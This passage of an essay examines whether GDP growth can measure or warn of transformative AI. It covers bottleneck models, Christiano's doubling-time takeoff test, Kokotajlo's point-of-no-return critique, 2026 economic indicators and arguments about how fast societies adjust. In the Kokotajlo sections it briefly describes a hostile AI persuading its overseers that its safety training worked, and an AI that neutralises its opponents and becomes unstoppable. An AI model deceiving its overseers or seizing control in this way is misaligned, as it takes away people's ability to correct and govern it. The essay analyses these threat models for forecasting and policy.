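*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) applies the argument to AI. In its example, an economy produces one good, with output growing 2% a year, until AI automates everything and makes a second good possible. People never tire of the second good. For 14 years, productivity in both industries grows 30% a year, and all the extra capacity goes into the new good, until people have 66 units of it for every unit of the old one. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in the new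 one stops improving. The old good is now only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows 1.5% a year. Without the new good, GDP would grow 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

Jess Riedel, replying under the post, thought this was Baumol's cost disease, the long-known effect in which industries that improve slowly take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Riedel built a version in which both goods exist from the start and growth slows in the same way, so the result comes from people's tastes and has little to do with automation or new products. On this view, AI is no more likely than earlier technologies to run into such unusual tastes, and the past is a reasonable guide. Riedel expects rapid GDP growth after full automation, provided some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

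Trammell replies that Baumol's effect concerns goods that already exist, while new goods could hold GDP down even if everything people buy today were available in unlimited quantities. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often the real economy will behave this way, and no model can settle that.

GDP growth can also soar because of changes that make people worse off. Banning string quartets would eventually raise growth from 1% to 5%. In a fully automated economy, the scarce goods holding growth down might be natural beaches, historical artefacts or the company of other people. Trammell notes that a government could remove these bottlenecks by making it illegal to rent out a beach or to work for pay. GDP growth would soar, but people would lose things they wanted.

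His own forecast shows that he thinks GDP is only loosely tied to technology. If robots can make everything, including more robots, the economy can grow about as fast as robots multiply. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he considers growth a million or ten million times faster than today's a natural central case for a fully automated world. But he also sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently prevent growth from rising more than tenfold. After including other ways growth could stay low, his median forecast for peak growth is about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. So someone who thinks AI will probably automate everything can still put the chance of growth ever passing 30% at about half.

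### Bottlenecks in production

GDP may also grow slowly because people really can't produce much more. Jones and Tonetti quantify Kremer's O-ring idea using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a surplus of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. They set σ to 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines and workers replace each other.

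They then ask what would happen if AI made one group of tasks infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

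Perfect automation of all thinking would therefore enlarge the economy by about a fifth if σ is 0.3 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

Their model also gives automation most of the credit for past growth. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. At the tasks they perform, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. If businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them any new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity would not have happened. (Productivity here means output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain.)

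These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated them in each decade. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, the machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for business as a whole. Their measurements of the past and the forecasts based on them therefore rely on ChatGPT's answers, though the general idea of bottlenecks doesn't.

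If AI continues the historical pattern, they expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 to be 13% higher than on the old trend. They also simulate an economy in which every industry's machines improve as fast as the computer industry's. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures date from March 2026. In his slides for a talk on 1 May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones shows growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fast scenario.

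Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then. It accepts the model but expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, growth would be limited mostly by things like energy, and much less by the scarcity of human labour. Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from this disagreement about timing, since Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario puts human-level robots in the 2040s or later. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces much of the wider disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

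Bottlenecks add to Kokotajlo's case that danger could come before growth. AI has to improve most of the things people do to make a whole country richer, but someone who wants to kill many people may need to succeed at only a few tasks. Jones gives the example of a virus deadlier than Ebola that takes three months to cause symptoms. He says in his slides that weak links make the benefits of AI arrive slowly, but that harms can come quickly.

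### Gaps that statisticians could close

Most complaints about GDP are about things it leaves out, which statisticians could in principle add. Free products are the best-known example. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, put OpenAI's paying subscribers at about 15.5 million in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The national accounts don't explicitly record the value the other 96% or so got for free. GDP-B (the "B" stands for benefits), a project led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, tries to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up a product.

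GDP also leaves out unpaid work. When a restaurant cooks a meal, the cooking adds to GDP, but when a parent cooks the same meal at home, it doesn't. In *Measuring Real Income with Leisure and Household Production*, Nordhaus (2009) thinks time may well be the most valuable input that the market accounts leave out. Other economists have proposed an expanded GDP that includes work done at home. Researchers could also put a value on better health, more leisure or nicer weather by asking what people would pay for them.

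Changes in quality are harder to account for, and the errors can be large. People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity to see in the dark, but an index that tracks the price of candles and then the price of light bulbs can miss most of what people gained by switching. William Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself. According to Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus*, he found that, after inflation, light in 1992 cost less than a thousandth of what it had cost in 1800. He concluded that economists had substantially underestimated the growth of both output and wages.

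Small errors of this kind compound. If official price indexes had overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year from 1800 to 1992, true wages would have grown about 2.6 times as much as the statistics show. An error of one point a year would raise that to almost seven times. Few goods have improved nearly as much as light, but Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, also concluded that official American figures understate growth.

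AI will make these gaps wider. Coyle and Poquiz point out that AI systems often improve greatly without any change in price. They also doubt that the national accounts will show how AI changes the way businesses work. If statisticians had recorded sales between industries during the industrial revolution, they would have seen growing sales of steam engines and growing output of cotton, but they would have had to count factories to learn that factories were replacing home workshops.

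Closing all these gaps would make GDP more useful, but it would not change the result with the string quartets. In that example, nothing is free, nobody produces anything at home, and the statisticians know every price and quantity exactly, yet GDP growth still falls when people become better off. Trammell accepts that a perfect GDP-B survey would solve the usual problem of new goods, but only if people shared the same homothetic preferences, which real people do not.

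### Comparing countries, years and futures

Economists still have good reasons to use GDP. It tracks prosperity closely across countries, between booms and recessions, and over the centuries. Trammell accepts all of these correlations.

The future with the fastest growth isn't necessarily the one to hope for. Trammell illustrates this with a world that has a long list of possible inventions. The first good grows 5% a year, the second 5/2%, the third 5/3%, and so on. People always gain from another invention, but the slowest-growing good eventually dominates their spending, so a world that stops after n inventions ends up growing at 5/n% a year. That is 5% with one good and 1% with five. Among these possible futures, the more prosperous ones always eventually grow more slowly.

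The familiar correlations between GDP and prosperity would still hold in that world. Richer countries would have more of every good invented so far. A bad harvest would reduce both GDP and prosperity, and both would rise over the centuries. An economist there could study every country and every year on record, find that GDP tracked prosperity almost perfectly, and still be wrong to prefer the faster-growing future. This is because possible futures differ in which inventions exist, while countries in the same year have much the same inventions to choose from.

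The example shows that GDP could mislead people about the future, but not how often it would. To prove that the link is weak across realistic futures, Trammell would have to list those futures and say how likely each one is. He doesn't try, because he thinks it's nearly impossible to get agreement on such a list. So Riedel could still be right that GDP will keep working about as well as it has so far.

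Still, the formula makes fast growth better evidence that something big is happening than slow growth is that nothing big is. GDP can't grow 30% in a year unless people are getting much more of what they spend their money on, even if those things are familiar. Growth of 2% is compatible with almost any change in goods that make up a small share of spending.

Trammell doesn't think any single number can replace GDP. He would track energy consumption to find out how quickly civilisation is using up the resources within its reach. To track how well off people are becoming, he suggests a measure he and Jones have worked on, which combines interest rates with the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. He sees a limited use for GDP growth as a guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, but even this assumes that people give things attention roughly in proportion to what they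 spend on them.

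## Doubling times as a test of a gradual AI transition

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test of AI takeoff speed based on world GDP. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

A four-year doubling means average growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means growth of 100%. Christiano expects the same order at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). None of these rates is slow by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). If each doubling can take as little as a quarter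 of the time the previous one took, the world could go from today's 23-year doubling to one of just under six years, then 17 months, then about four months, with all three completed within eight years. The acceleration that Roodman found in the historical data would easily pass the test, since each doubling there takes about two-thirds as long as the last.

Christiano wanted to know whether society would get a warning before very powerful AI arrived. He argues that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would still be enormously useful. A weaker AI might therefore push growth to 50%, probably years before any AI could double the economy in a year. Without that warning, governments might face a world that looked like 2018, except that one project was about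 to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Yudkowsky doubts that a system with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was of little use an hour before it became critical. He also thinks that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economic statistics. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes months. As for whether people would act on a warning, he points to Covid, which caused widespread alarm but didn't lead governments to build many more vaccine factories.

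### How much warning a pass would give

Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is AI output plus human output. Human output starts at 1 and grows 3% a year, while AI output starts at a and multiplies by k each year. The total doubles over the next year if

1.03 + ka = 2(1 + a), or a = 0.97 / (k − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 97% as much as people do. If AI output quadruples every year, the doubling begins at about 49%. Working backwards from that moment gives the growth people would have seen in the years before.

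| | AI output triples each year | AI output quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 6% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Year 3 | 23% | 12% |
| Year 4 | 52% | 36% |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Total output after four years (start = 1) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Result of the test | Slow | Fast |

The boundary is at about a 3.2-fold increase a year. The two economies get opposite results, but people in both would live through about two years of unprecedented growth. So an economy can pass the test without four years of obvious upheaval.

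The tripling example comes from a comment by Christiano under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. In it, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. But he put almost all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary, where, by the arithmetic above, the result matters least. He thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which in this simple model means a fast takeoff. That might not happen, because people and AI can produce more together than separately. If AI handles short tasks while people handle long ones, for example, AI starts adding to output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thinks the effect is small enough to ignore, because the slowest part of any process limits the whole.

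The test has a more basic weakness as a warning, which is that it may confirm a fast transition only when it is too late to act. A completed four-year doubling shows that the transition is slow, but nobody can be sure it is fast until output has doubled within a year.

### Two thresholds for dating AI

Ajeya Cotra set her threshold for a different purpose, to help Open Philanthropy estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy wanted a date because it had to decide how to divide its money between AI and other causes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She made this definite by requiring growth to become ten times faster, so that the economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25, which is the 20–30% a year in her definition.

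Her full definition is based on how much the software would accelerate growth if people used it everywhere it was profitable, but people often leave out that condition. Transformative AI could therefore exist while law, habit or a shortage of computers kept actual growth at 3%, and someone waiting for growth of 20% could miss it.

Davidson checked Cotra's forecast using the top of her range, 30%. He found a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave the survey somewhat less weight because the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and nobody had shown them the long-run record or asked them about explosive growth. In later work he distinguished how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects spread. He measured the first by the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive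 tasks and AI that can do all of them.

Cotra and Davidson chose a tenfold increase in growth as a marker because nobody could mistake it for a decade of ordinary strong growth, not because something goes wrong at that speed.

### Has output ever failed the test?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output had failed Christiano's test, applying it to doublings of any length. For each date in a long series of estimates, the researchers measured how many years output had taken to double. They then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

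They found that the test failed twice, both times around the spread of farming. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC, when earlier doublings had probably all taken more than 24,000 years. Towards the end of the period before 10,000 BC, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling required $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

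There was also a near failure in the Middle Ages. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but not in the twelve centuries before. The period doesn't count as a failure because an earlier doubling was complete by 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so if the data are right, growth sped up gradually enough to pass the test when industry arrived, but not when farming did. One case each way gives little basis for estimating the odds for AI.

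The data may well be wrong. The series comes from Wikipedia, which took most of it from the same DeLong estimates that Hanson used. The two failures depend on a handful of population guesses thousands of years apart, and changing one of them could remove a failure or create another. In May 2020, AI Impacts also added a note to its page saying that the spreadsheet behind the search is "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the last update that September.

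### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, the contact author for that search, became the main critic of using GDP in this way. He thinks forecasters should instead try to date the point of no return, which might be the day someone switches on a dangerous system, the day its training ends, or some earlier date when people settled on a bad plan.

He has several reasons for thinking that growth could easily come second, besides the years it takes to build factories and displace established firms. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a political faction might be able to afford a single system costing a million dollars a day as its secret adviser. A hostile AI also doesn't need to defeat everyone. If the people who could stop it are a small group of worried researchers, it only has to help persuade those in charge that its safety training worked,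 and some respected people will be saying that anyway.

Other routes don't need a scheming AI. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add little to output. Persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety rules. Or research tools might improve so quickly that laboratories would build something much more dangerous before the previous generation of inventions reached the market.

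GDP can also give false reassurance. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and soon nobody can stop it. But it is far too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though the AI became unstoppable before growth rose. This is more damaging to the test than a false alarm would be, because people relying on the test would be reassured when it was already too late to stop the AI.

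He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer. These include smaller failures to learn from first, important AI systems that differ from one another instead of all being copies of one model, people who are worried, several groups close to the lead, and a world that is already visibly strange. Growth probably correlates with these conditions, but he doubts the correlation is strong.

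### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, and by 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks it was already too late by then for anyone else to change which cultures would dominate the world. Yet world output was still close to its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

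A commenter replied that the test should look at the leading countries rather than the world total. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for its output, grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold in the six thousand years before 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to fifty-fold. On this view, anyone watching the leading countries would have known by 1700 that something extraordinary was under way.

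Kokotajlo agreed that the leading country's GDP is a better gauge, because growth should speed up there first. He also conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. But the commenter's figures for Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, partly support him, because growth there barely rose, from 0.11% a year before 1500 to 0.13% in the two centuries after. Tracking the leading country's GDP only helps people who know which country to watch, and for the Aztecs that was Spain rather than Britain.

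In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo stood by it and said most of the risk from AI comes from cases where the point of no return arrives before growth accelerates. Christiano still disagreed. He expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so that each generation has months or years to affect the economy before a substantially better one replaces it. If he is right, the lag Kokotajlo relies on could be short.

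GDP also has the advantage that governments publish it. There is no such published figure for the point of no return, which may not even have a single date, since Kokotajlo himself expects a period in which people gradually lose influence over the future. One reader suggested looking for the years in which the risk rises fastest, but ran into the problem that the risk depends on choices people haven't yet made. Kokotajlo answers that it is better to work on making the right definition precise than to adopt a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing what to study, but less helpful to a government that needs a rule it can apply next year.

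### Why productivity can fall first

Economists have long known that a major invention can lower measured productivity before raising it. They call steam engines, electric motors and computers general-purpose technologies because many industries use them. In a summary of this research, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that firms must go through a costly reorganisation to benefit from such a technology, and that it may at first reduce output, productivity and employment.

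Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The company then buys a new kind of machine and has ten workers spend a year redesigning the work around it. The other 90 make 90 units, so output per worker falls by 10%, even though the ten are creating something valuable. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the machine has improved it by only 15% since the start. The statistics understate progress while the company is investing and overstate it afterwards.

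Factories needed this kind of reorganisation to make full use of electricity. Owners first used electric motors to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, a change that took decades.

If AI follows this pattern, growth could dip just as the technology becomes important, and a warning system based on GDP would wrongly suggest that change was slowing. The lag might be shorter for AI, because it can do some of the redesigning. As with Jones's weak links, the delay would hold back the benefits more than the harms.

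### Twelve indicators in 2026

By 2026 there was enough AI in the economy to test some of this. In June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a Takeoff Tracker, later renamed the Transformation Tracker, which follows twelve American statistics that should rise if AI starts to drive explosive growth. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) takes three of them from a list William Nordhaus drew up in 2021, when he concluded that such growth was not near. The table compares the July readings with those in the paper's June version.

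| Indicator | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the supply chain | Neutral | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
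| Computing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Mild |

Capital's share of income is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. If machines did all the work, it would approach 100%. The supply-chain version measures how much of each dollar spent on a product, such as a computer, goes to capital across all the suppliers involved. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any human labour. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

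To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for runs of high or low readings. They first convert shares with the formula ln(s / (1 − s)) so that the trend can't exceed 100%. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019, keeping the trend flat at its 2010 level. They grade the evidence as strong if the indicator's average over the past year is higher than 95% of the simulations, mild if it is between the 80th and 95th percentiles, and contradictory if it is at or below the 20th.

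Because the researchers hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator can reach "strong" just by continuing its trend from before modern AI existed. According to the lab's own notes, both of the strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and R&D, continue their historical upward trends. The researchers chose this approach deliberately, since they count a continuing trend as evidence, but it means that "strong evidence" here doesn't imply that AI has changed anything.

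Even if the flat trend were right, about one in five indicators, or between two and three of the twelve, would score mild or strong by chance. In July, six did, which is more than chance would suggest, but the indicators overlap, and old trends account for at least two of them.

The interest rate is the most interesting of the twelve because it can move before growth does. People who expect either to be much richer soon or to face a catastrophe have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. A high rate therefore wouldn't show which of the two they expected. The move from neutral to mild was small, and the lab described rates in both months as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

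Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note revised in August, found no decisive evidence of transformation overall, and the lab's main page still carried the same conclusion in November. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had been more optimistic about productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his view that a productivity revival was under way, led by a small group of users whose AI agents did weeks of work in hours. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, explained higher American productivity differently. Tighter immigration rules and a fall in temporary work had removed many low-productivity jobs, which raises the average even if no worker becomes more productive. Five months later, the lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth.

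### What the flat figures support

So AI agents could complete long pieces of skilled work while growth figures in the US, where many of them were developed, looked much as before. The benefits missing from GDP are too small to explain this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans gained $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, which is only about half a percent of US output. The same report finds productivity gains on narrow tasks, but the evidence for the economy as a whole is early and mixed.

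Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap. About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but using it is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it. Regulation may explain more of the gap. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that governments could keep AI from changing housing or medicine while it became very capable elsewhere. It also suggests that the same rules are unlikely to stop researchers from using AI to make AI safer, so slow growth need not mean slow progress on safety.

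A third possibility is that AI is less useful for real work than its test scores imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmark scores. The benchmark length is 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Slow adoption can't easily explain this, because the companies that make AI are the keenest to use it. Naam still calls AI's real abilities impressive, and an AI that performs far below its benchmark scores can be good enough to do something dangerous.

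The 2026 figures fit all three explanations, but the explanations lead to different forecasts. If adoption is the problem, growth should rise as firms reorganise, perhaps suddenly. If regulation is the problem, growth should rise first in lightly regulated industries. If AI still fails at much of the work people need, growth won't rise until AI improves.

They support Kokotajlo's claim that AI can advance a long way without much effect on GDP, so we can't infer from ordinary growth that AI is still weak. They don't show that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, because the danger could be delayed as long as the benefits. They also don't refute Christiano, whose test has no result yet.

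But the longer the world goes without AI-driven growth, the harder it is for a takeoff to be both slow and early. If the first one-year doubling begins in 2030 and world growth is about 3% in 2026, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 for the takeoff to count as slow. Kokotajlo has noticed that he and Christiano draw different lessons from the lack of AI-driven growth. Christiano and Cotra mostly conclude that very powerful AI is further away, while Kokotajlo mostly concludes that it will come without an economic warning.

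## Whether people and institutions can keep up

Even if growth figures give poor warning of a catastrophe, fast change could do harm because people and institutions need time to adjust. The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic version of this argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944), where he discussed the enclosure of English farmland.

### Polanyi on sheep and machines

From the late fifteenth century, English lords fenced off fields and commons that villagers had shared, and turned much of the land into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepts that this was economic progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool trade eventually employed many who had lost their farms. But sheep need few workers, so the lords tore down houses and evicted families who had no other way to make a living. In Polanyi's view, whether those families recovered depended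 on how fast they lost their old work compared with how fast they could find new work.

The Crown tried to restrain enclosure for about 150 years. Nineteenth-century historians called its laws futile because they did not stop enclosure. Polanyi answers that a law can fail to stop a change and still do good by slowing it down. He writes that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction" and may be easier for a government to control.

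His principle may be right, but this example doesn't establish it, because his evidence that the laws slowed enclosure is thin. He gives no figures for the speed of enclosure with or without them. He even says that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, because lords put their own servants on the juries, and ploughing a single furrow across a pasture could be enough to escape a penalty.

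Polanyi blames the slums and long hours of the Industrial Revolution on more than the speed of change. He thinks they also came from a new kind of economy, in which labour and land were for sale like anything else and governments had stopped protecting people. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* nevertheless finds an implicit mathematical model in his book, in which the harm depends on how fast the economy changes relative to how fast society adjusts. It adds that slowing the economy has downsides, which Polanyi's modern admirers often ignore.

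### How much changes before anyone responds

This comparison of rates is easy to make exact. Suppose institutions take L years to respond to a problem, and whatever is causing the problem doubles every D years. By the time the response arrives, the cause has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D).

| Doubling time | Response takes 1 year | Response takes 5 years | Response takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
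| 23 years | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 4 years | 1.19 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |

A regulator might need five years to write safety rules for delivery drones. If the number of drones doubles every 23 years, there will be 16% more when the rules come out. If it doubles every year, there will be 32 times as many, and rules written for a few hundred drones may be useless for ten thousand.

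The formula treats response time as constant, however fast the world changes. Only the ratio L/D matters, so if institutions responded twice as fast whenever doubling times halved, faster change would leave them no further behind. The formula also treats officials as planning for the world as it was when they started, although they could allow for growth. It is relevant to harm only if harm increases with the quantity that is doubling.

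Which quantity is measured can matter more than anything else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate it grows about 1,800-fold in five years, while a world economy growing 3% a year gets 16% bigger. Someone who used GDP in the formula would think that AI regulators had plenty of time.

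### The same automation at two speeds

In most real cases, the effects of a change's speed are hard to separate from the effects of its size. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, separates them with a model that compares slow and fast adoption of AI, where AI eventually automates the same amount of work in both. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow version and 4.4 years in the fast one.

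Workers who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining. The number who complete it each year is

Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where U is the number in the queue, Z is the system's capacity, and ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no congestion. With a short queue, this is close to ρU, so everyone moves through at the normal pace. With a long queue it approaches Z, and adding more people only makes everyone wait longer. In the main scenario, Z is 2.625% of the workforce a year, which equals the peak rate of job loss in the slow version. In the fast version, job losses peak at about 8.7% of the workforce a year.

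Some people give up waiting and go onto disability benefits or retire early. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slow version to 26% in the fast one. Firms have little reason to prevent this, because a firm that automates a job doesn't pay for the losses this causes other people in the queue. Even in the slow version, one extra job loss at the peak costs those people the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

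Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that speeding up is worth it overall if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. The threshold rises to 12% if one counts only market output and ignores the value of free time to people who stop working. Many AI developers expect far larger gains, which would justify faster adoption in this model.

Even the fast version needn't involve very high growth. A 7.2% gain spread over that adoption curve would add only about two percentage points to annual productivity growth at its peak. A quarter of displaced workers could leave the labour force permanently while the economy grew about as fast as it does in a strong recovery.

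The 8% comes from data on displaced workers, but the 26% comes from a simulation and depends on retraining capacity staying fixed. Governments could expand that capacity, though it would take time. The model also assumes that automation doesn't directly make workers more productive in the jobs they move to. If it did, more of them would find it worth waiting.

### An adaptive limit for AI

Cleo Nardo, who proposed *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* in 2023, makes a stronger claim, which is that going too fast brings no benefit at all. The argument runs as follows:

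1. There is an adaptive limit, a fastest rate at which the economy can adjust to new technology.
2. Exceeding it generally brings no social or economic benefit.
3. Exceeding it brings serious costs and risks, from unemployment and fraud to extinction.
4. AI is already exceeding it.
5. Therefore, people should slow AI down.

The first premise is plausible if it allows for different limits for different people and institutions. A programmer can switch tools in an afternoon, while a university needs several years to produce graduates with different skills. Nardo estimates that adjusting to something like ChatGPT takes five to ten years. The estimate, which Nardo calls a rough intuition, is based on how long people study, how often they change jobs and how long big government projects take.

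The second premise is the weakest. Nardo reasons that people get the full benefit of a technology only after prices, jobs and investment have adjusted to it. OpenAI released GPT-4 about three months after the first version of ChatGPT. Nardo argues that if the economy needed five to ten years to adjust to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until 2028–2033 and people would have been no worse off.

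Commenters pointed out that the two adjustment periods can overlap. A company that starts using AI in 2024 doesn't have to spend years on an old model before it moves to a new one, just as many poor countries adopted mobile phones without building landlines. One commenter thought that a much better model would help programmers and writers within a month. Another replied that such people are unusual and that the average American would take years to notice. This may be true, but those few people would still benefit early. A third suggested that the ancient Romans could have done nothing with a tank, but that NASA in 1960 could have used a crate of pocket calculators almost at once. How quickly an invention helps depends on what people already have and know, so the second premise can't be true in general.

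Nardo's best reply doesn't depend on the second premise. Nardo guesses that the first ChatGPT would eventually move about 10% of labour into different work and GPT-4 another 4%, and argues that it is better to spread this over five or ten years than to squeeze it into three months. That is the third premise, and Levy Yeyati's model supports it. But without the second premise, slowing AI down has a downside, and Nardo has to show that avoiding the harm is worth delaying the benefits.

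The fourth premise compares release dates with adjustment times, but a new model doesn't disrupt jobs until people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that institutional friction, cost and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems may slow adoption, which would give workers and governments more time. The flat productivity figures of mid-2026 suggest that these obstacles have been strong so far. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers judge AI's output on thousands of realistic tasks from their own fields, and found broad improvement across the tasks rather than sudden jumps in a few. It concludes that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond. The obstacles might weaken if AI agents learned to handle long and varied projects by themselves, because employers would then have less reorganising to do.

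Nardo's cap would have allowed training runs of up to 10^24 arithmetic operations in 2022, with the limit rising tenfold every five years. If a better method halved the computation needed for a given result, computation used with that method would count double. GPT-4 was well over the limit, and OpenAI could not have released it under the cap until March 2029.

The figure of 0.2 is roughly how fast training runs grew before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, and isn't derived from the five-to-ten-year adjustment time. Nardo offers it as a target to rally around, like the 2°C target for global warming. Under the cap, AI models could still grow 10- to 100-fold during a single adjustment period, and Nardo doesn't show that people could absorb that. One commenter preferred to stop until researchers understood AI better. Another worried that if the cap grew more slowly than chips improved, spare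 computing power would pile up, and anyone who broke the rules could use it to leap far ahead. The cap doubles every 18 months, a little faster than the traditional two years for chips, so this would become a problem only if chip progress sped up.

### Slow growth in Britain, fast growth in East Asia

Growth rates don't measure how hard a change is to live through. Industrialising Britain's output grew less than 2% a year until 1830, or at most about 10% in five years. Yet Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that real wages rose only 12% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose 46%. He named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

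| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
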